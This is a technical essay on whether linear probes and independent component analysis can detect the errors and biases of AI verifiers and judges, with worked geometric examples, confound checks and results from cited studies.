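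Sometimes y and e coincide, up to a reversal. The small verifier that Villuri and colleagues studied answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. Because v was always 1, its errors were exactly the 600 invalid conclusions, and the probe with an AUROC of 0.964 detected both validity and error. The verifier's own scores already carried information about validity, since the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference favoured "YES" in every case, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With the new threshold, the verifier rejects some valid conclusions and accepts some invalid ones, so a probe that detects validity no longer also detects error.

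### Errors at opposite corners

Suppose the hidden state contains y along one axis and v along a perpendicular axis. Each verdict then falls on a corner of a square:

| | Rejected (v = 0) | Accepted (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right (y = 1) | false rejection | true acceptance |
| Candidate wrong (y = 0) | true rejection | false acceptance |

The errors occupy opposite corners of the square, as in exclusive-or. The two error corners have the same midpoint as the two error-free corners, so no hyperplane can separate the two groups, although y and v are each perfectly separable.

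Requiring only good ranking instead of perfect separation does not solve the problem. Any linear score has the form av + cy, plus a constant that doesn't affect ranking. True rejections score 0, false acceptances a, false rejections c, and true acceptances a + c. If a is positive, false acceptances outrank true rejections, but true acceptances outrank false rejections. If a is negative, both comparisons reverse. The same holds for c with the other two pairs of corners. Errors therefore win exactly half of the comparisons whatever the weights, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when all four corners are equally common. Adding random noise with the same distribution at each corner doesn't change this.

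If the four corners are equally common, the verifier is right only half the time. But the AUROC is also 0.5 for a good verifier with 45 true acceptances, 45 true rejections and 5 errors of each type. This happens because the two types of error are equally frequent and true acceptances are as frequent as true rejections.

Accuracy can look better than this because, with equal numbers of verdicts at the four corners, a hyperplane can separate the false acceptances from the other three corners and classify 75% of verdicts correctly. But it ranks every false rejection below every sound verdict.

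The argument works for any two different directions, so the axes do not have to be perpendicular. In Villuri and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter verifier, the direction from the average invalid conclusion to the average valid one was about 79° (cosine 0.19) from the direction that determines the verdict. The verifier's score still ranked conclusions well by validity, so readings along two directions can be related even when the angle between them is large.

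Among accepted candidates, v is always 1 and an error is a wrong candidate, so a probe for y separates the errors. Among rejected candidates, the errors are the right candidates, so the same probe works with its sign reversed. Since the verdict is known, a researcher can train a probe for y and report an error wherever its prediction differs from v. This rule is not linear in the hidden state, but it needs only a linear probe and the verdict.

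How well the rule works depends on the probe. Qwen3-4B, a larger verifier in the same experiment, was wrong on 82 of the 1,200 conclusions. Villuri and colleagues' probe gave the correct answer on 63.4% of these and on 95.0% of all conclusions. By these figures, the rule would flag about 82 verdicts, about 52 of them real errors. This is useful when only 7% of all verdicts are wrong, but the rule would miss the other 30 errors.

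### A lenient verifier

Most verifiers make one kind of error more often than the other. In the next example, a verifier judges 100 candidates, and its hidden states again sit on the four corners. The right-hand column of the table gives approximate figures for Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks. These figures are calculated from the pass rate (40.2%), acceptance rate (71.7%) and balanced accuracy (58.3%) that Campos and colleagues report.

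| Verdict | Worked example | Qwen3-Coder, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance | 40 | 33 |
| False acceptance | 35 | 39 |
| True rejection | 15 | 21 |
| False rejection | 10 | 7 |

In the worked example, a hyperplane that isolates the false acceptances classifies 35 + 40 + 15 = 90 verdicts correctly and misses all 10 false rejections. No hyperplane does better on these corners, because every hyperplane misclassifies at least one corner and the false rejections are the smallest. The best possible AUROC is 35/45, or about 0.78, since false acceptances outrank all sound verdicts while false rejections rank below all of them. A report of "90% accuracy at detecting errors" would be true, but the detector would miss every error of one type. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate for each type separately.

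In such lopsided cases, the verdict also predicts errors. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the programs that Qwen3-Coder accepted on BigCodeBench were wrong, while about a quarter of its rejections were. Predicting errors from the verdict alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61, compared with 0.639 for the probe that Campos and colleagues trained on full hidden states.

By contrast, gpt-oss was a strict verifier on LiveCodeBench. It accepted only 44.6% of the programs although 80.4% were correct, so most of its errors were false rejections. Predicting errors from the verdict alone would give an AUROC of about 0.81, and the probe reached 0.829. The comparison is rough because the 0.81 estimate uses one of the three data splits and the probe's score is an average over all three. Even so, the probe could have achieved most of its score by detecting the verdict, so the score is weak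 evidence that gpt-oss represents its own errors.

### How a mismatch can become separable

The four-corner problem assumes that the hidden state contains only y and v. A network could also compute their disagreement and store it as a further feature. Two rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are enough:

e = max(0, v − y) + max(0, y − v).

If a feed-forward layer writes this sum along a third direction, the errors lie farther along that direction than the sound verdicts, and a plane halfway between the two groups separates them. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) observes more generally that one additional dimension is enough to make exclusive-or linearly separable. Whether errors are linearly separable therefore depends on what a given verifier computes, and not on geometry alone.

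A verifier may not carry a clean error signal at the moment of its verdict, because a network that can compute the disagreement between its verdict and the correct answer could also use it to reverse the verdict, and training for accuracy would favour that. The signal seems more plausible in an off-the-shelf VLM that nobody trained to verify, or in text that follows the verdict.

Whether a claim about an image is true depends on the image and the claim together. For example, if the third bar is tallest in one chart and the fourth is tallest in another, the claims "the third bar is the tallest" and "the fourth bar is the tallest" are each true of one chart and false of the other. If the hidden state were just the sum of a chart vector and a claim vector, the four chart-claim pairs would form a parallelogram with the true pairs at opposite corners, and no linear boundary could separate them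 from the false pairs. The model must therefore combine the chart and the claim non-linearly before truth can be linearly separable in the hidden state.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way such a step can arise in text-only language models (not verifiers). They trained a one-layer model on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as a country's capital followed by a politician's nationality. The attributes in each sequence were either both correct or both random, so recognising whether the first was correct helps to predict the second. Real text has a weak version of this regularity. In a corpus of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

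In a simplified version of the model, the hidden state at the first attribute is a sum of contributions from the subject and the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no hyperplane separates true from false pairs at this stage. They take two subjects with their correct attributes and swap the attributes. The two true states have the same sum as the two false ones, as in the exclusive-or problem.

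The contributions of a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel, so true pairs have shorter vectors than false ones. The next operation, layer normalisation, divides each vector by its length. This turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction, because a component that was the same for all inputs becomes larger for true pairs. For example, if this component is 1 and the lengths are √2 for a true pair and 2 for a false one, it becomes 0.71 for the true pair and 0.5 for the false one, and a threshold at 0.6 separates them.

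Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar result when they let the one-layer model learn its own word vectors and attention. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, rather suddenly, and only in the activations after the normalisation step.

Larger models also have a linear truth signal, though it may arise differently. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier distinguished true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the signal built up gradually across many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created it. They present their mechanism as one possibility among several, and it concerns only y. Tracking the truth of a text helps a model predict what comes next, but nothing in the training set-up rewards it for tracking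 whether its own verdict is wrong.

### Several kinds of error

Real verifiers make more than two kinds of error, including those caused by length and position preferences, and each kind could shift the hidden state along its own direction. If these directions are linearly independent of one another and of everything else that varies, then some vector w has the same positive dot product with all of them, and one hyperplane separates all errors from the sound verdicts. A probe with direction w blends the separate error directions. Its success would not show that the verifier has a general error direction, and steering along w might change several behaviours at once.

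The error types could also share a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are types. For example, three types might push the state in directions 120° apart within a plane, with the sound verdicts in the middle. A line can separate any one type from the rest, but no line can separate all three from the centre, because the centre is their average. A linear probe for "error" would therefore fail, even though each type can be identified from its position in the plane.

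Errors can also be encoded non-linearly, with one projection carrying two features, one in its sign and the other in its size. Suppose u·h is 3 for a confident acceptance, 1 for a hesitant one, −1 for a hesitant rejection and −3 for a confident one. The sign gives the verdict and the size gives the confidence. If the hesitant verdicts are the wrong ones, the errors lie at −1 and 1, between the correct verdicts at −3 and 3, so no single threshold separates them. Squaring the projection gives 1 for errors and 9 for correct verdicts, so any threshold between 1 and 9 separates them. From a linear probe, the projection would appear to contain no information about errors, even though its size identifies them perfectly.

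Campos and colleagues tested a code of this form. They trained a probe to read the verdict from their six-dimensional subspace and used |p − ½|, where p is the probe's estimated probability of "Yes", to measure how far to trust the verdict. This value grows with distance from the probe's boundary, regardless of side. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, it predicted sound verdicts with an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.699 for an ordinary linear probe on the full hidden state. When the programming language changed between training and testing, the figures were 0.728 and 0.668. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, the size code did worse than the linear probe (0.695 against 0.829), probably because it discards the verdict, which is highly informative about this strict verifier's errors.

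To tell some of these arrangements apart, a researcher can train a probe to distinguish one type of error from sound verdicts and then apply it to another type. In idealised cases, the outcomes would be:

| Arrangement of two or more error types | One hyperplane for all errors? | AUROC on a type the probe has not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | yes | well above 0.5 |
| Perpendicular directions | yes | about 0.5 |
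| Opposite ends of one axis | no | well below 0.5 |
| Three directions 120° apart in a plane | no | well below 0.5 |

On the four corners, which are the combinations of verdict v and true label y, false acceptances (v − y = 1) and false rejections (v − y = −1) lie on opposite sides of correct verdicts (v − y = 0). The test needs many examples of each type of error, far more than the few dozen that Kuang and colleagues sorted by hand.

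## What a probe may detect instead of the error

Suppose a probe ranks the chart verifier's wrong verdicts above its sound ones with an AUROC of 0.9, on charts outside its training data. It is tempting to conclude that the verifier represents its own errors. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The probe predicts from the hidden state whether a new verdict is wrong.
2. Nothing that merely tends to accompany errors explains this success.
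3. Therefore, the hidden state represents the error itself.

Held-out data support only the first premise. For example, a probe that only detects crowded charts can be as accurate on the test charts as on the training charts. Testing the second premise requires a comparison in which the suspected correlate cannot help the probe. Such comparisons cannot rule out every correlate, but a few correlates are so common that any study of error probes should check them.

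### Labels that match the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. The model is text-only, and it answered questions rather than verifying answers. The questions came from three benchmarks, 250 from each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). Each question got its label from its benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the question's last token identified the type with 100% accuracy in cross-validation.

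A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100% accuracy, necessarily, because the two sets of labels are identical. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. For example, αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. Accuracy stayed near 100% when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the four-option questions, so the number of options is not the only feature that identifies the benchmark.

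Sahoo and colleagues then removed format features from the hidden states, a procedure called residual analysis. They used ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

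This conclusion is too strong. Each reasoning type corresponds to one benchmark here, so the regression would have removed the difference between the types even if that difference had nothing to do with format. Ordinary regression on group membership leaves every group with the same average, and ridge regression nearly does. When equally large groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic probe has weights of zero and can only guess. The method therefore practically guaranteed a fall to chance, whatever the hidden states contained. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. The experiment does show that the original 100% is not evidence for separate reasoning types, because any difference between types in these data could also be a difference between benchmarks.

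Residual analysis is more informative when the nuisance variable and the label overlap only partly. Suppose one component of the hidden state is 1 for errors and 0 for sound verdicts, and the verifier judges equal numbers of charts and photographs, with errors on 80% of the charts and 20% of the photographs. Regressing out the image type subtracts 0.8 from the charts and 0.2 from the photographs. Errors then have values of 0.2 on charts and 0.8 on photographs, and sound verdicts have values of −0.8 and −0.2, so a threshold at 0 still separates them. But the average gap between the groups has shrunk from 1 to 0.64, which makes the signal harder to find in noisy data. If a probe still detects errors after the regression, that is good evidence against a linear effect of the regressed variables, but a probe may fail because the regression removed real signal.

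It is better to avoid the overlap by taking errors and sound verdicts from the same dataset, and then to measure how much simpler inputs can explain. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight operations in the written reasoning of text-only models, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used only a passage's position reached an average AUROC of 0.718, one that used only the passage's words reached 0.849, and a probe on hidden states reached 0.937. The words alone therefore account for about four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing. Without retraining, the probe reached 0.938 and 0.948 on two new datasets.

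Jeong and colleagues found that these operation probes performed almost as well on passages with factual errors (AUROC 0.955) as on error-free passages (0.971). This matters for error probes because, if a model makes most of its errors in arithmetic, a probe that recognises arithmetic will predict errors without detecting them.

A probe on a multimodal verifier needs two baselines. One is a classifier that receives only the text of the claim, and the other is a probe on hidden states from runs in which a black image replaces the original. If either baseline predicts errors as accurately as the original probe does, there is no reason to think that the original probe detects a mismatch between the claim and the image.

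### Recognising items

A probe may also recognise individual items and recall their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

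| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network scores 97.3%, about as well as the linear probe, but it can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. A control task measures performance on new occurrences of familiar items, whereas shuffling the labels tests whether a separation in the training data is meaningful.

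For the chart verifier, a researcher could give each chart a random label, train a probe to predict the label from some claims about each chart, and test it on other claims about the same charts. If the probe succeeds, it can recognise individual charts, so an error probe could have memorised which charts are hard. Putting all claims about a chart in either the training data or the test data prevents this.

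Both charts of a matched pair also belong on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the probe can give the test chart the label of its near-copy in the training data. This raises the score if the two charts have the same label, but can push it below 0.5 if one verdict contains an error and the other is sound.

Selectivity is only a rough check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs too much from the real one, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's ability to memorise.

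### Difficulty

Hard items cause more errors, so a probe can predict errors by detecting difficulty. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied four text-only reasoning models on mathematical problems. Linear classifiers used the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the model would eventually solve it. They were right for 96.7–98.9% of held-out questions, half of which the model solved. The model had not begun to reason at that token, so there was no mistake to detect. The classifiers must have used some property of the question, probably its difficulty for the model.

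Zhang and colleagues accept that difficulty may explain part of the result, and they tested simpler predictors. Predictions from the benchmark alone were 63–67% accurate, and predictions from text features such as length and notation were 56–72% accurate. The hidden states therefore contain more information than these predictors use, but length and notation are poor measures of difficulty. When training and test questions came from a single benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 89–96% on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam and 70–89% on GSM8K, a set of school problems.

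Classifiers trained on Humanity's Last Exam flagged 90.5–100% of the unsolved questions in GSM8K and in a competition benchmark. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the measure ignores solved questions, so a classifier that flagged every question would score 100%.

A probe that seems to detect a model's errors may instead detect the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is a useful signal for stopping a hopeless attempt early, but detecting it doesn't show that the model represents its errors. Difficulty could also explain the results of the error probes of Yuan and colleagues and of any probe for counting errors in crowded scenes.

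The best control compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same item. If a model writes out solutions, a researcher can sample several for one question. But a verifier that gives its verdict in a single token has the same hidden state before the verdict each time the input is repeated, even if random sampling returns "+" once and "−" the next time. The researcher has to vary the claim instead, and compute the AUROC only from pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict on the same chart. A score that depends only on the chart ties in every such pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The paired claims should also match in the height gap between the bar in the claim and the tallest bar, because a smaller gap can make a claim harder to judge.

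*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control. Its probes separate successes from failures using hidden states from different positions in a text, and some positions have higher success rates than others. The control trains a second probe after shuffling the labels among the states at each position. This probe can learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual cases. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one text-only model and 0.263 for another. For verifiers, the same control would shuffle labels among the verdicts on each chart. The second probe could then learn only which charts are hard, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something other than chart difficulty.

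### Outcome instead of validity

A probe may learn to predict the final outcome without detecting whether a reasoning step is valid if its training labels are based on that outcome. Wang and colleagues, for example, labelled a step by whether a model could still reach the right answer from it.

*Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous manuscript under review at a journal, compares a linear scorer trained on labels for the final answer with one trained on labels for each step. Both rate individual steps from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, as it reads short solutions to arithmetic and logic problems. The problems come in pairs in which the same line of text, such as "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10", is right for one set of inputs and wrong for the other. Some wrong steps lie on a side branch that does not affect the answer, so a solution can contain an invalid step and still reach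 the correct answer.

The most useful measure is the AUROC for step validity, computed separately for solutions with right and wrong final answers and then averaged. The outcome is constant within each group, so a probe cannot improve its score by predicting the outcome.

| Measure | Trained on final answer | Trained on step validity |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with outcome fixed, arithmetic | 0.679 | 0.730 |
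| AUROC with outcome fixed, logic | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| Valid copy of an identical step scores higher, arithmetic | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| Valid copy of an identical step scores higher, logic | 99.5% | 100% |
| First invalid step found, arithmetic | 66.9% | 62.6% |
| First invalid step found, logic | 83.1% | 96.1% |

With the outcome fixed, the scorer trained on step validity is better in both domains, and much better in logic. The comparison of identical steps hardly distinguishes the scorers, partly because a scorer can sometimes choose correctly by predicting the outcome. When an invalid step ruins the answer, its valid copy comes from a successful solution.

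The arithmetic results also show that training on the right target does not guarantee a better detector. The scorer trained on final answers found the first invalid step more often than the other scorer, and the gap widened with unfamiliar wording, where the rates were 67.1% and 43.8%. Each scorer was trained only once, so small differences between any of these figures mean little.

### Good ranking but too many warnings

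A probe can rank failures well and still be of little use as an alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a policy, not a verifier, that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. In a simulator, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. A linear probe then separated the last steps before a failure from other steps of the failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972. But it also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run when nothing covered the image.

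Some of these warnings were inevitable, because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the same clean runs. Some may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 clean runs without a warning system. A higher threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures.

The AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how rare failures are. Suppose 500 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, and a probe flags 80% of these and 10% of the correct ones. It produces 400 correct warnings and 950 false ones, yet its AUROC would be about 0.93 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance. The area under the precision-recall curve takes rarity into account. It averages precision, the share of warnings that are correct, over all levels of recall, the share of errors that are flagged. It was only 0.352 for the robot probe.

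Even the 0.972 may be too optimistic. The training and test runs shared the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed. The positive steps also come late in many failed runs, because a run without an earlier failure event counts as failing when time runs out. The step number alone might therefore have ranked the steps quite well, which could be tested with a baseline that uses only that number. When Mahato and Ren applied the probe without retraining to runs with a shifted camera image, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

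They describe their result as retrospective separability and propose a stricter test with new starting positions and separate trials on new seeds, tasks and image changes. Confidence intervals would be based on whole runs, because adjacent steps are too similar to count as independent evidence.

Testing a probe on new data is demanding, but the result can be ambiguous. If performance drops, the probe may have relied on a quirk of the training data, or errors may look different in the new setting. If performance holds, the probe may still be detecting a confound that is present in both datasets, such as crowding in charts and photographs.

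### A test for an informativeness direction

A direction that appears to represent a judge's informativeness bias may instead represent image difficulty. In the benchmark pairs that Zou and colleagues used, the images for which the more informative answer is wrong may be harder than the rest. A researcher who draws charts with software can keep the difficulty the same across images.

Each item is a pair of charts that differ only in whether the third or the fourth bar is tallest. The height gap between these two bars is the same in both charts. The question is which bar is tallest, and the two possible answers are the third bar and the fourth bar.

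Every answer has a plain and a rich form. The rich form adds facts that are true of both charts, such as the title and the range of the axis. The plain form repeats itself until the two are within five words of each other. Zou and colleagues equalised lengths in this way, with GPT-4o extending the shorter answer under instructions to add no information. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and in three versions:

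- Even: both answers are plain.
- Helpful: only the right answer is rich.
- Misleading: only the wrong answer is rich.

The misleading text for one chart is the helpful text for the other, so the wording alone does not show which version the judge received.

The researcher keeps only charts that the judge gets right in the even version, in both orders. If the judge then chooses wrongly in the misleading version, the reason is probably not that it can't read the chart. There should be enough such errors to study, since LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open VLM, was wrong on two thirds of the benchmark pairs in which the less informative answer was better.

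The researcher finds the direction by training a probe on the hidden state at the last token before the verdict, using misleading prompts. The label is 1 if the judge picks the rich, wrong answer and 0 if it picks the plain, right one. The researcher uses separate sets of chart pairs for training, choosing the layer and the final test, without splitting any pair between sets. Three comparisons on the test set then distinguish between the main explanations.

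| Comparison | What stays fixed | AUROC expected for a bias direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong against right choices in misleading prompts | Length, informativeness, number of bars, height gap | Well above 0.5 in both orders |
| The same charts and labels, but with hidden states from the even version | The chart | Close to 0.5 |
| Misleading against helpful prompts with the same text, where the judge picks the rich answer for both charts | Wording and choice | About 0.5 |

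The researcher should compute the first comparison separately for each answer order. A direction that represents only "the first answer wins" would score above 0.5 when the rich answer comes first and below 0.5 when it comes second.

The second comparison tests for differences in difficulty that remain after matching. The even prompts show the same charts without a rich answer, so their hidden states can reflect difficulty but not the effect of informativeness. If the AUROC is 0.85 in the first comparison and 0.82 in the second, the direction mostly measures which charts are hard.

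In the third comparison, the judge makes the same choice in response to the same words, and only the chart determines whether that choice is wrong. A direction for the preference should not distinguish the two cases. A score well above 0.5 would mean that the direction also responds to the conflict between the answer and the chart, which would be more surprising.

A final test is to apply the direction, without refitting, to real photographs from the benchmarks. The researcher should check the human labels first, because Zou and colleagues had to correct some by hand. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that described a single track in the snow, although the photograph shows several. If the direction predicts errors on charts but not on photographs, it may be specific to charts or to artificially lengthened answers.

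## Finding error directions without labels

A probe can find a direction only for an error that a researcher has already defined and labelled. If the chart verifier also makes mistakes that nobody has thought of, labels for position and length preferences will not reveal them. Researchers can instead split the hidden states into components without labels, then check which components correlate with which errors.

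*Identifying and Mitigating Reasoning Errors in VLM Verifiers via Activation Decomposition*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026, appears to be the most direct attempt to find error directions without labels in multimodal verifiers. According to its abstract, independent component analysis (ICA) of the verifiers' activations yields components that correspond to position preferences, length preferences and other error patterns. Steering along these components changed the associated behaviours predictably. A small trained add-on, called an adapter, then steered the verifier along the same components, varying the correction by token and task. This improved verification accuracy and reduced position bias.

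The abstract does not name the models, data or layers, or describe the further error patterns. It also gives no effect sizes or number of components, so the strength of the results is unknown. The inference from an ICA component to an error pattern depends on how ICA works, so readers can still examine it.

### How ICA separates mixed signals

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people who speak at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights. The general model is

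x = As = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ,

where x is the observed vector, s₁ to sₙ are the unknown source signals, and a₁ to aₙ are the columns of the mixing matrix A. If A has an inverse W, called the unmixing matrix, then s = Wx.

To estimate A and s from x, ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution. Independence means that the value of one source gives no information about the others, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two variables that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be 0.

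### A judge with two signals

Consider a judge that compares two answers about a chart, and suppose that its hidden state has only two entries and contains two signals. The position signal P is +1 for pairs where something draws the judge to the first answer, whatever that answer contains, and −1 for pairs where it is drawn to the second. The length signal L is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The signals are independent, and both values of each are equally common. The hidden state is

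x = P × (3, 1) + L × (1, 3).

| P | L | Hidden state | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (4, 4) | (1.41, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (2, −2) | (0, 1.41) |
| −1 | +1 | (−2, 2) | (0, −1.41) |
| −1 | −1 | (−4, −4) | (−1.41, 0) |

ICA first centres the data by subtracting the average hidden state, which is already zero here. It then whitens the data, making the entries uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. The variance is 16 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 4 along the diagonal (1, −1), so whitening takes these diagonals as new axes and divides the coordinates along them by their standard deviations, 4 and 2. The resulting points form the same shape as Hyvärinen and Oja's four points, so the new entries are uncorrelated but not independent. Only a rotation is still needed to recover P and L.

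To find the rotation, ICA uses the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. The original signals should therefore be the least Gaussian projections of the whitened data. One measure is kurtosis, which for a projection y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

kurt(y) = average of y⁴ − 3.

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0. Along either axis of the whitened data, y takes the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the kurtosis is −1. At 45° to the axes, y is always +1 or −1, and the kurtosis is −2, which is the farthest it gets from 0 at any angle. The two projections at 45° are P and L. If P and L were Gaussian, the whitened data would form a round cloud and the kurtosis would be 0 at every angle.

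FastICA, a widely used algorithm, finds such a projection by repeating the update

w ← average of [z g(w·z)] − average of [g′(w·z)] × w,

and dividing w by its length after each step. Here z is a whitened hidden state and g is the derivative of the function that measures non-Gaussianity. For kurtosis one can use g(u) = u³, which makes the second term 3w. From a starting point of (0.8, 0.6), one update of the example gives (−1.376, −1.368), or (−0.709, −0.705) after rescaling. That is already within 0.2° of the right line. To find further components, the algorithm keeps each w perpendicular to the others.

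Because kurtosis depends on fourth powers, a few extreme hidden states can dominate it. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* shows that almost any error function can replace kurtosis, including ones that are robust to outliers. A common choice is log cosh(u), whose derivative is g(u) = tanh(u).

The update in the example found −P instead of P. Both fit the model equally well, because reversing the sign of a source and its column in A leaves x unchanged. Doubling a source and halving its column also leaves x unchanged, so researchers fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1. The order of the components is arbitrary too. Researchers therefore have to check which behaviour accompanies a positive score on "component 12" before they can interpret it.

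Real hidden states are harder to decompose. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied FastICA to three text-only language models, none of them used as a verifier. With a million hidden states per layer and a strict stopping rule, FastICA converged for only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. It succeeded for 10 layers after they rescaled every hidden state to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its components were stable.

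A verifier that gives its verdict in a single token provides far less data, only one hidden state per verdict. After centering, a thousand of these states span at most 999 of 4,096 dimensions, so the researcher has to reduce the dimension before whitening. With too few verdicts, ICA may also pick a direction along which one unusual verdict lies far from the rest, because such a projection is extremely non-Gaussian.

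### Reading a component and writing it

In the example, the unmixing matrix gives

P = (3x₁ − x₂)/8 and L = (−x₁ + 3x₂)/8.

The vector that reads the position signal is therefore proportional to (3, −1). The vector that writes it, which is the change in the hidden state when P increases by 1, is (3, 1). The two are about 37° apart because only the reading vector must be perpendicular to the column for length, (1, 3), so that length doesn't affect the reading. In general, a component's reading and writing vectors point the same way only if its column is perpendicular to all the other columns.

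A researcher who confuses them when steering would change two preferences while believing they had changed one. Adding (3, 1) raises the position score by 1 and leaves the length score alone, but adding (3, −1) raises the position score by 1.25 and lowers the length score by 0.75. The opposite mistake, measuring position by the dot product with (3, 1), gives 10P + 6L, which also depends on length.

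Liu and Han therefore keep a reading map and a writing map, and use the writing map for interventions. The weights of a linear probe are a reading vector, so a probe that detects an error well does not necessarily give a good steering vector. Steering with a probe's directions can still work, and El-Shangiti and colleagues raised counting accuracy this way, but it may also change other signals.

A successful intervention does not identify the writing vector either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a steering vector produces the same behaviour if we add to it any direction that does not affect the output.

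### What other decompositions assume

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions with the greatest variance. In the example, the first is the diagonal (1, 1), which accounts for 80% of the variance. The hidden state's position is proportional to P + L along this direction and to P − L along the second. Together, the two components describe the data perfectly, but each mixes the two preferences. PCA can also miss a preference that causes little variance, and so can ICA when researchers first use PCA to reduce the dimension.

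The difference of class means requires labels. Subtracting the average hidden state for P = −1 from the average for P = +1 gives (6, 2), the correct writing direction, but this result depends on balanced data. If the first answer is longer in 75% of the pairs with P = +1 and in 25% of those with P = −1, the difference is (7, 5), which includes some of the length signal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering with such vectors is also less reliable when the differences between individual examples point in different directions.

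A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary can contain more vectors than the hidden state has entries, whereas standard ICA returns at most one component per entry. The method assumes that each feature is inactive on most inputs. This assumption fits a feature for a rare topic better than a length difference, which is present in nearly every pair of answers. Training also takes a lot of computation. Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

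*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between steering directions that researchers derive from examples of a behaviour and those they select from a prebuilt dictionary. ICA components are closer to the dictionary type because ICA finds them without reference to any behaviour.

In Liu and Han's tests, a few ICA components predicted concepts such as the topic of a news article better than a few principal components did, and about as well as features from public sparse autoencoders. But ICA and the autoencoders often found different directions. For some ICA components in GPT-2 Small, the closest autoencoder direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and for others about 0.75. The components found therefore depend partly on the method, and finding one for an error does not mean that the model itself is divided that way.

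### Matching a component to an error pattern

To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose the first answer is longer and the judge favors whichever answer comes first. Swapping the answers moves the hidden state from (4, 4) to (2, −2). The position score stays at 1, while the length score changes from 1 to −1.

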